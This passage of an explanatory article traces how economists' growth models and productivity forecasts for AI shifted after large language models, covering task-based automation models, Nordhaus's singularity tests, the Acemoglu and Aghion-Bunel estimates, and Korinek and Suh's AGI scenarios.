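# How economists' assumptions about AI changed after large language models: from task automation to AGI scenarios

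## How growth models treated automation before large language models

Growth economists study why output per person rises over decades and how the gains are divided between workers and the owners of machines, buildings and software. Since at least the 1960s, their models have included machines that take over human work. In the 2010s, some economists began using such models to study how artificial intelligence would affect growth and wages, and they mostly treated AI as a continuation of earlier automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter written in 2017 and published in 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old and includes the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip.

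Large language models, the text-generating systems that most people first encountered as ChatGPT in late 2022, led some economists to change their assumptions about AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), for example, models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. Other economists kept the older assumptions and still derive small gains from AI. The two groups share most of their equations, nearly all of which predate 2022.

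### Splitting growth into its parts

Output growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians attribute part of it to the use of more labor and capital, and the rest to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital.

In 2025, for example, output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labor input (hours, adjusted for the make-up of the workforce) 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Statisticians combine the two inputs by weighting each by its share of income. The published figures imply weights of roughly 0.38 on capital and 0.62 on labor, since 0.38 × 2.7 + 0.62 × 1.1 comes to the 1.7 percent that the Bureau reports for combined inputs. Subtracting 1.7 from output growth leaves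 about 0.9 percent for TFP. The Bureau reports 0.8, and the difference is due to rounding.

The weight on labor is the labor share, the fraction of income that pays for work. The same figures also show capital deepening, which is growth in output per worker from giving each worker more capital. Capital grew 1.6 points faster than labor in 2025, and multiplying that by the weight on capital, 0.38, gives about 0.6. Output per unit of labor rose by about 1.5 percent, so 0.6 points came from capital deepening and the rest from TFP. From 1987 to 2024, TFP accounted for less than half of the growth in output per hour, which grew 2.0 percent a year while TFP grew 0.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*.

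Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, and it varies widely from year to year. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, it rose 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell 1.1 percent in 2022. TFP reflects returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology, so one good year is weak evidence about AI or any other single cause.

Automation should show up most clearly in the labor share, because when machines take over work, the income from that work should shift from labor to capital. For most of the twentieth century, that did not happen. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed stable growth rates and income shares among the basic facts of growth, and modelers have tried to match those facts ever since. The stability has since weakened. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts the US labor share at 54.1 percent in early 2026, a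 record low, down from 65 percent in the early 1950s, though its measure runs lower than the weight given above. Still, the question that shaped the pre-2022 models was how growth and the labor share could have stayed so steady through two centuries of mechanization.

### Tasks, and who does them

In a task-based model, output comes from combining many tasks, each performed by either labor or capital. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit David Champernowne with the first such model, in 1961. Later authors built on the version in Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998).

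Firms give each task to whichever factor does it more cheaply. Suppose a typist earns $20 an hour and transcribes 8 pages, at $2.50 a page, while a machine rents for $30 an hour and transcribes 10, at $3 a page. The firm keeps the typist. If the typist's wage rises to $25, a typed page costs $3.13 and the firm switches to the machine. In a country where typists earn $5, firms keep using typists. Zeira used this rule to explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries, arguing that firms adopt labor-saving machines only where productivity is already high, and that adopting them widens the gap. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a firm that switches when the two costs are equal gains nothing from the switch itself. It gains afterwards if the machine keeps improving faster than the typist did.

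In the simplified form that Aghion and colleagues give of Zeira's model, the tasks multiply together, and once firms have assigned labor and capital in the best way the whole economy reduces to

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labor, A overall productivity, and α the combined weight of the tasks that machines perform. Capital's share of income is also α. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so a rise in A pays for more machines, which raise output again. Output per worker therefore grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 percent, that makes 1.5 percent a year when machines hold a third of the task weight, 2 percent at one half and 5 percent at four fifths.

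In Zeira's original model, automation should have steadily raised both growth and capital's share, but the Kaldor facts contradict both predictions. Nakamura and Zeira later conceded that the model implies zero TFP growth and a labor share that falls to zero.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed a fix in *The Race between Man and Machine*, which they circulated from 2016 and published in 2018. In their model, automation displaces workers from tasks they used to perform, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the work that remains. Wages can therefore rise or fall. In the formula above, the wage equals labor's share times output per worker. If automation cuts that share from 0.60 to 0.55, output per worker has to rise by more than 9 percent for the average wage to increase.

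In their model, the invention of new tasks protects workers over the long run, because these tasks are more complex than the old ones and people have the advantage in them at first. For example, if people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks and firms automate five, people are left with 55. If inventors then create five new tasks that only people can do, and five obsolete machine tasks drop out, people are back at 60. Cheaper labor pushes the economy toward this balance by making it more profitable to invent uses for labor. But as BBVA OpenMind notes in a survey of these models, the capital share stays constant only if new labor-intensive tasks keep arriving. The balance would fail if AI could learn each new task as quickly as people invent it.

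### The elasticity of substitution

Aghion and colleagues found another way to reconcile automation with steady growth, one that needs no new tasks. It depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution across tasks, written σ, and the standard formula is

Y = [ Σ aᵢ × xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and the weights aᵢ add up to one. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the multiplied version that Zeira's model uses.

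An example with two equally weighted tasks shows the effect of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1, and only the first task grows. When σ is 2, a tenfold increase in the first task raises output to 4.3 and a hundredfold increase raises it to 30. When σ is 0.5, the same increases raise output to only 1.8 and 1.98, and output never exceeds 2 however much the first task grows. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, and the scarcest task limits output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, meaning that every product needs them and their slow improvement holds back everything else.

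With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in the first task also cuts its price so much that its share of spending drops from half to 9 percent, and the rest goes to the task that did not improve. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up expanded. Growth then depends, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

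Complementarity and new tasks are hard to combine as explanations. Nakamura and Zeira's model needs an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) above one, because otherwise firms would not want every new task. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding one may lower output because it can become another bottleneck. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by having new tasks replace old ones.

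### A constant fraction of what remains

In the central case of Aghion and colleagues, machines perform a fraction β of a fixed range of tasks. Capital K is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and labor L is spread evenly over the others, so each gets L/(1−β). Tasks are complements. Each year firms automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still perform. Nothing else about technology changes.

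With σ at 0.5 and overall productivity set to 1, the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand:

Y = 1 / ( β²/K + (1−β)²/L )

Suppose θ is 1 percent a year, the workforce stays the same size, and investment keeps the capital stock at three times yearly output. These numbers are illustrative but close to the case that Aghion and colleagues simulate.

| Tasks left to people | Years from start | Output | Average wage | Labor share |
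|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 69 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 25% | 139 | 13 | 10.6 | 81% |
| 10% | 230 | 73 | 53 | 73% |
| 1% | 461 | 6,730 | 4,530 | 67% |

Growth stays a little under 2 percent a year and approaches that rate in the end. The labor share falls toward two thirds rather than zero. In the last row, people perform only 1 percent of tasks but still earn two thirds of all income, because automation has made the other tasks so cheap that buyers spend little on them.

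The steady growth has two sources. Each year the same workforce works on 1 percent fewer tasks, so each remaining human task gets 1 percent more labor. Because there are also 1 percent fewer of these tasks, they limit total output less. Together, these effects produce 2 percent annual growth. For other values of σ below one, the long-run growth rate is θ/(1−σ). Automation in this setting has the same effect as making workers more productive while spreading capital more thinly, a result that Aghion and colleagues call surprising.

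People are never fully replaced in this case because it assumes that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Firms automate 1 percent of all tasks in the first year, but only 0.1 percent a year by the time people hold a tenth of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues chose this path to see whether automation could be compatible with balanced growth, and did not derive it from what machines can do.

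The result also holds only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with working out that if θ is too high, capital's share goes to 100 percent. In the table's economy, where 21 percent of output is invested and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, θ can be at most about 8 percent. Above that, human work becomes less scarce faster than machines accumulate, and machines become the bottleneck.

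A further weakness is the assumption that automation is the only kind of technical change, which Aghion and colleagues themselves call too extreme. Machines also improve after they are adopted, as tractors did after replacing horses. Once overall productivity rises as well, growth or capital's share generally drifts upward. In one simulation in the chapter, productivity rises 2 percent a year, automation proceeds at just the pace that holds capital's share constant, and the growth rate climbs for 150 years. To produce results resembling recent American history, Aghion and colleagues had automation switch on and off in thirty-year spells. According to Jones and Tonetti, later work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu gives a firmer basis for the balance by showing that automation raises capital's share, better machines lower it, and the two effects can offset each other well before automation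 is complete.

### Nordhaus looks for a singularity

While these models were taking shape, William Nordhaus of Yale asked whether the data showed any sign of the opposite outcome, a "singularity" at which machine intelligence improves so fast that growth takes off. Computer scientists had long discussed the idea. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) turned it into a growth model with two inputs, labor and rapidly improving "information capital".

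The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. This elasticity differs from σ. Firms can move tasks from labor to machines, so capital and labor as wholes may be easier to substitute than one task is for another. If the capital-labor elasticity is below one, better computers eventually stop raising growth. If it is above one, computers take over production, and growth rises without limit because information capital helps produce more information capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls almost to zero, but their wages are growing 200 percent a year by year 80.

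An economy on that path should show symptoms early. Nordhaus looked for seven of them in US data.

| Expected symptom | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods whose prices fall fast | Slight shift the other way, costing about 0.1 percent of growth a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | 1.3 percent a year on average since 1949, drifting down | Negative |
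| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Decline slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell slightly | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Intellectual property went from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 in 2012 | Positive |
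| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.1 after 2000 | Negative |

For the two tests with positive results, Nordhaus calculated how long the trends would have to continue before a singularity. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share passes 80 percent. Starting from about 40 percent and rising half a percentage point a year, the share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would have to continue for more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but called the conclusion tentative and invited others to keep rerunning the tests.

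Nordhaus (2017), a revised version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used a different list of tests but reached the same conclusion. The revision directly examined the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which was too close to one to tell whether it was above or below. It also checked whether official statistics had missed a productivity boom and found no evidence of one. Four of the six tests on the new list were negative or ambiguous.

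The tests suit the kind of takeover Nordhaus's model describes, which appears gradually in the national accounts. They would give much less warning of a sudden change in what machines can do. In the economy shown in the earlier table, every measure stays close to normal while people still do even 1 percent of the tasks, and would have looked just as normal the year before a machine learned to do the rest.

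### Full automation as a limiting case

Economists were already familiar with the idea of a machine that could do any human work. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the economics Nobel, wrote in 1965 that in his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do." Yet he did not expect productivity to accelerate greatly as a result, which Nordhaus thought was inconsistent with his prediction about computers.

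Aghion and colleagues worked out what happens if machines perform every task. Labor drops out of the production formula, and output is proportional to capital, Y = A × K. Machines can then build more machines without being limited by human labor, and each improvement in A raises the growth rate, not only the level of output. With the numbers behind the earlier table, growth would jump from 2 percent a year to 16 percent as soon as the last task was automated. They also showed that automating research could produce infinite output in finite time. These results were published before ChatGPT, but as extreme cases in a model that mainly dealt with gradual automation. After 2022, some economists made them a central part of their analysis.

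Whether it belongs there depends on premises that the older models took as given. One is the range of tasks that AI can do, which Nordhaus doubted anyone could settle in advance because people and jobs are so complicated. On that account, a singularity would need AI that can do hands-on work with patients and change flat tires as well as solve equations. The speed at which the range widens matters just as much. In the illustrative economy above, the labor share is stable when θ is 1 percent but not when it is 8 percent. Nordhaus argued in the revision that superintelligent machines would take over the automation of tasks and then automate them faster than new ones were invented.

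Economists also disagree about whether AI replaces workers or only some of their tasks. Nakamura and Zeira treat a job and a task as the same thing, but acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a taxi driver not only drives but also makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car replaces the driver only if something else does those other tasks. If AI takes over most of what people do, growth depends on what is still scarce. In the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, the scarce input is human labor on the tasks that have not been automated. Nordhaus's list of scarce inputs also included energy and natural resources.

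## Estimates that count exposed tasks and cost savings

After ChatGPT appeared, governments, banks and investors wanted to know how much AI would add to growth over the next ten years. Long-run growth models do not supply such a number, because they do not specify how many tasks machines will take over or how soon. Economists instead estimated what share of the economy's tasks language models could help with and how much cheaper those tasks would become, then multiplied the two, a method the economists Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado call "task accounting". Forecasts, most of them made this way, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year.

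Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the lowest of these forecasts. He expects AI to raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's calculation relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When the cost of one task falls slightly, TFP for the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times that task's share of total spending. With many tasks, the contributions add up:

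TFP gain ≈ Σ sᵢ × cᵢ

where sᵢ is task i's share of GDP and cᵢ is the fraction by which its cost falls. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and software makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

Firms also respond to the lower cost by using more bookkeeping and moving some workers to other jobs. For a small change, these responses add almost nothing, because firms were already putting each worker and each dollar where it earned the most. The last dollar was worth about the same in every use, so moving it brought hardly any gain. For small changes, then, the gain does not depend on the elasticity of substitution. An economy held back by weak links and one whose tasks easily replace each other both gain 0.2 percent from cheaper bookkeeping. This reasoning requires competitive markets and fails once the changes are large.

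A forecaster who expects a large gain therefore has to argue that AI will affect a large share of the economy or bring large savings. Acemoglu considered this the equation's main merit. He wrote that it "disciplines any GDP and productivity effects from AI" in the abstract of his April 2024 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

### Acemoglu's four inputs

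The published estimate is a product of four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The first is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, about 20 percent. It comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 reviewed the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts as exposed if AI could do it alone or help the person doing it. The ratings are judgments about potential, made without timing any work.

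The second input is the share of exposed tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand to AI within ten years, which Acemoglu set at 23 percent. He took the figure from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of computer-vision systems with the cost of the workers who do the same visual tasks and found that US firms would gain from automating 23 percent of those tasks at current prices. The study covers only computer vision, so applying its figure to language models is a loose analogy. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026) carried in translation, Acemoglu also defended a figure of roughly a quarter by pointing to how slowly electricity, computers and earlier computer vision spread.

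Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 percent, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects within the decade. This figure is the source of the "5 percent of tasks" that press reports attribute to Acemoglu.

The third input is a 27 percent saving in labor costs on those tasks, the average of results from two experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a US firm that gradually gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant, which suggested replies during online chats. They compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, and measured a productivity gain of 14 percent. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks from their own fields and let some of them use ChatGPT, which brought a gain of 40 percent. Acemoglu left out an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers gained 55.8 percent from a coding assistant, because he considered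 the task too narrow.

AI saves on wages, but firms still have to pay for the offices, computers and other capital that the tasks use. The fourth input, labor's share of the value produced in exposed tasks, accounts for this. With a labor share of 53.5 percent, a 27 percent saving on labor reduces the total cost of a task by 14.4 percent. Multiplying that by the 4.6 percent of tasks affected gives 0.66 percent. The 2024 draft's figure of 0.71 percent still circulates, and a labor share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 is enough to explain the difference.

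A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year, enough to raise long-run US TFP growth from 0.8 percent a year to a little under 0.9.

Acemoglu thinks even a ten-year gain of 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A customer-service firm can soon tell whether a reply solved the problem, which gives an AI system clear examples of success to learn from. In other tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and nobody has an objective measure of success. He expects smaller savings on those tasks and lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent. For example, if 27 percent of the affected work is hard to learn and AI saves only a quarter as much on it, the gain falls from 0.66 to 0.53 percent.

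GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also brings more investment. The eventual rise in output is the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income, as in the simplified version of Zeira's model. Official US figures imply a labor share of 0.62, so a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises GDP by about 1.1 percent. The increase can be larger if AI itself requires heavy investment. Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. People have to save and invest to get the part of the gain that comes from extra capital.

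### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Philippe Aghion, a co-author of the 2019 chapter on AI and growth, soon redid Acemoglu's calculation with Simon Bunel in *AI and Growth* (2024). They kept the formula but replaced three inputs, and estimated a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center, a research center that Acemoglu co-directs, shows the two calculations side by side in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page updated in November 2026 where visitors can enter their own values. The page also includes a 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic, that uses nearly the same formula.

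In the table below, the last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and switches to Aghion and Bunel's inputs one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
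| Labor share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The fourth input is not a real disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel simply took the 57 percent in Acemoglu's draft.

Aghion and Bunel's strongest objection is to Acemoglu's 23 percent figure. Svanberg and colleagues measured which tasks were profitable to automate at current costs, so using their figure for the whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. They also calculated what would happen if costs fell by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel combined those scenarios with an estimate that computing costs fall 22 percent a year, and concluded that about half of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate after ten years. At 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Neither figure allows for firms that are slow to adopt AI once it is profitable. Acemoglu's lower figure can be read as including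 that delay, although Svanberg and colleagues did not measure it.

The case for 60 percent exposure is weaker. That figure comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared what AI can do with the abilities that jobs require rather than rating individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this study gives no GDP share and assume that the share would be similar. AI may have some of the abilities a job requires without being able to halve the time its tasks take. Another study that rated individual tasks, by Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues, found 18.5 percent exposed in rich countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. With exposure at 20 percent and Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs, the gain is 2.3 percent over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. About two thirds of their estimate therefore depends on the broader definition of exposure.

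To estimate the labor saving, Aghion and Bunel put Peng's result for programmers back into the average and used a longer-run result for customer service, where the gain rose from 14 percent in the first month after workers got the assistant to about 25 percent after three months. Using the longer-run result seems fair for a ten-year forecast. But the resulting average saving of 40 percent comes from programming, professional writing and chat support, which all suit language models well, and they apply it to tasks across 60 percent of the economy. Those tasks probably include many on which AI saves less labor.

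The annual gain ranges from 0.07 points, with every input at the lowest value they considered plausible, to 1.24 points, with every input at the highest. They also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, as factories reorganized around electric motors. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. In both cases growth fell back once the technology had spread. The two increases suggest a boost of 0.8 to 1.3 points from AI, but this method assumes that AI's effect will be similar in size, which is what they were trying to estimate.

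### The OECD, Goldman Sachs and Penn Wharton

Most other estimates fall between these two or somewhat above them. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD started from task-level gains and exposure, as Acemoglu did, but added separate assumptions about how many firms would adopt AI and a model of how industries buy from one another. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth, which is higher because it includes capital deepening. A later version widened the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated gains of 0.3 to 0.7 points in the United States and up to 50% smaller gains in other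 G7 economies.

In 2023, before Acemoglu's forecast, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years and eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent, as quoted in Tom Cunningham's 2025 compendium of growth forecasts. Readers often compare the first figure with Acemoglu's 0.07, which measures TFP growth rather than labor productivity growth. Multiplying Goldman's figure by labor's share of income gives roughly 0.9 points of TFP growth, still more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The forecasts also cover different periods, since Goldman's ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI, while Acemoglu's include the years before that.

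The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added timing to Acemoglu's framework in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), using an adoption schedule based on how earlier technologies spread. According to Cunningham's summary, the group treats 40 percent of labor income as exposed, twice Acemoglu's share of GDP, but estimates that AI adds only about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth.

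### Testing the method

Hulten's theorem is only a first-order approximation, as critics often note, but this makes little difference for inputs as small as Acemoglu's. The elasticity formula used for the earlier growth models gives the full effect of a 14.4 percent saving on 4.6 percent of spending, including the responses that Hulten's theorem leaves out. TFP rises 0.69 percent with σ at 0.5 and 0.77 percent with σ at 2, compared with 0.66 percent under Hulten's theorem. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the formula gives 7.7 and 8.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent under the theorem.

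The approximation fails for much larger savings. If AI cut costs by 90 percent on half of all spending, the simple formula would put the economy's total saving at 45 percent. The full calculation gives 57 percent when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and 82 percent when σ is 2. The same resources could then produce 2.3 times as much in the first case and 5.5 times as much in the second. With savings this large, the elasticity matters as much as the number of tasks AI can do.

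The formula also caps the estimated gain. If AI could do every task at a profit and cut labor costs to zero, the first three inputs would each be 100 percent, and the gain would equal the labor share, 53.5 percent, or 4.4 percent a year over ten years. Hulten's formula leaves out the feedback from machines building machines, which made growth jump in Aghion and colleagues' case of full automation. A forecaster who uses the formula is in effect assuming that AI will not come close to full automation within the period, so the low result cannot count as evidence for that assumption.

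A more practical weakness is that the exposure ratings and all three productivity experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Acemoglu did allow for some progress. In the 2026 essay, he describes the 20 percent as a forecast of what AI would be able to automate by the end of the 2020s. He expected AI to handle simple office and cognitive tasks by then. Work that needs judgment, reasoning along several lines at once or social skills would take longer, and physical work would have to wait for better robots. He also doubted that society would let AI take over air traffic control, psychotherapy or the running of companies. But he kept the savings per task at the level measured with early tools. If AI saved 54 percent of labor costs on the affected tasks instead of 27, the ten-year gain would double to 1.3 percent.

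The calculation also leaves out two possible sources of growth, new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper's biggest problem is that it claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but omits the most important channels. The objection has force because earlier technologies did more than make existing tasks cheaper. A count of the tasks that clerks performed in 1990, for example, would have missed web search. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, but add that someone still has to test the materials in a laboratory. They say their estimate could also be too high, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power and could keep new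 competitors out.

Acemoglu left out advances in science because he thought large ones were unlikely to affect output within ten years. He counts some new tasks as harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, which could raise measured output while making people worse off. But he also told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement people, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He complains that AI companies are aiming at automation instead, so his decision to leave out new tasks rests partly on a judgment about what the industry will choose to build.

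Other evidence suggests that the measured savings are too high for the economy as a whole. Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers in many controlled studies tell participants to use the tool and train them in it. Ordinary employees may get neither. Acemoglu adds in his essay that engineers spend much of their time fixing code that AI wrote, and that radiologists have trouble combining their own expertise with AI output.

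National statistics cannot yet show whether the smaller or larger forecasts are right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appeared small. They attributed the recent pickup in US productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. These findings are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a larger gain that has not arrived yet. TFP varies so much from year to year that even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would be hard to see in a year or two of data.

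### Why Acemoglu has kept the estimate

Acemoglu has not raised his estimates since 2025. In June 2026 he gave Lichtenberg the same figure of 5 percent of tasks, along with the 0.55 percent TFP gain from the 2024 draft. Two months earlier he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). But he called AI potentially very important and transformative in an October 2026 exchange on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

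In the July 2026 essay, however, he concedes that AI models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected, though he still sees few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. His estimate therefore now depends more on slow adoption and less on limited capability. If faster progress has raised the share of work that AI could automate from 20 to, say, 40 percent, the 5 percent figure holds only if firms automate one in eight of those tasks within the decade instead of one in four.

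Acemoglu cites electricity to argue that adoption will be slow. New York and London had central power stations by the early 1880s, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. Aghion and Bunel use the same history to argue that the gains should come in the next few years, because they put the delay at about thirty years and count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. The comparison supports either conclusion, depending on when one dates the start of AI.

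His other example is speech recognition. Acemoglu has dictated his work since 1997, when he injured both arms and began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that was already about 95 percent accurate. He expected rapid improvement, but writes that dictation software for personal computers is only slightly better today than in 2000. The last few percent of errors were hard to eliminate, and each one can change the meaning of a sentence, so users have to check everything. The same problem affects any attempt to automate a job completely. But much of the delay occurred because the company that bought Dragon went bankrupt within months and a later owner turned from consumers to hospitals and businesses. Setbacks at one company are weak evidence about a technology that many firms are now racing to apply.

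Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for truly huge productivity gains from automation, which would overturn his estimate, "we really, really need something close to AGI." He doubts that it is near because current models do poorly at too many parts of real work, such as reading a room or connecting ideas from different fields.

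## Models in which AI eventually performs every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh model output and wages as AI approaches the point where it can do everything people do, a point Acemoglu doubts is near. Their baseline model covers only cognitive tasks. They take the equations of Aghion and colleagues and add an explicit assumption about how difficult human work can get. They look closely at the last stage of automation, when wages can collapse while output grows faster than ever.

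### Tasks ranked by compute

Forecasters who count exposed tasks usually take them from O*NET, which lists "teach theories of economics" as a single task. Korinek and Suh divide work much more finely, into what they call "atomistic tasks" that are close to basic brain functions. Teaching economics includes recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding a student's question and reading students' facial expressions.

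They assume that the list of atomistic tasks never changes. On their account, even prompt engineering only recombines old tasks, such as defining the desired output, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. This assumption removes the protection that workers have in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where people have an advantage in newly invented tasks. If every new job consists of old atomistic tasks, machines that can perform those tasks can do the new job as soon as someone invents it.

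Korinek and Suh rank the tasks by the computing power, or compute, that a machine needs to perform them. This ranking often differs from how hard a task feels to people. Adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, while walking over uneven ground takes many. At any moment, machines can perform every task below a frontier of automation and none above it, and the frontier rises exponentially. Korinek and Suh compare this to Moore's law, under which the performance of computer chips doubles about every two years. They also note that the compute used in the most advanced AI systems had been doubling about every six months.

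Whether AI eventually performs every task depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity. If human work has no maximum complexity, some tasks always lie beyond the automation frontier. Korinek and Suh model this case with a long-tailed (Pareto) distribution, so that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the central case of Aghion and colleagues. If there is a most complex task, a frontier that advances exponentially passes it in finite time, and every task is then automated.

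Korinek and Suh argue that the complexity of the tasks humans can perform has a maximum because the human brain has finite computing capacity. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how far away the maximum is. If automation took 300 years to reach it, people alive today would see the same economy as if there were no maximum. Korinek and Suh also point out that a society may refuse to automate some tasks, which has the same economic effect as those tasks being too complex for machines.

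### Why wages rise and then fall

Tasks in the model are complements, and one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor in any automated task. The effect on wages is easiest to see with a fixed stock of capital, so the table below applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with nine units of capital, one unit of labor, σ = 0.5 and overall productivity A = 1.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
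|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.6 | 4.3 | 66% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

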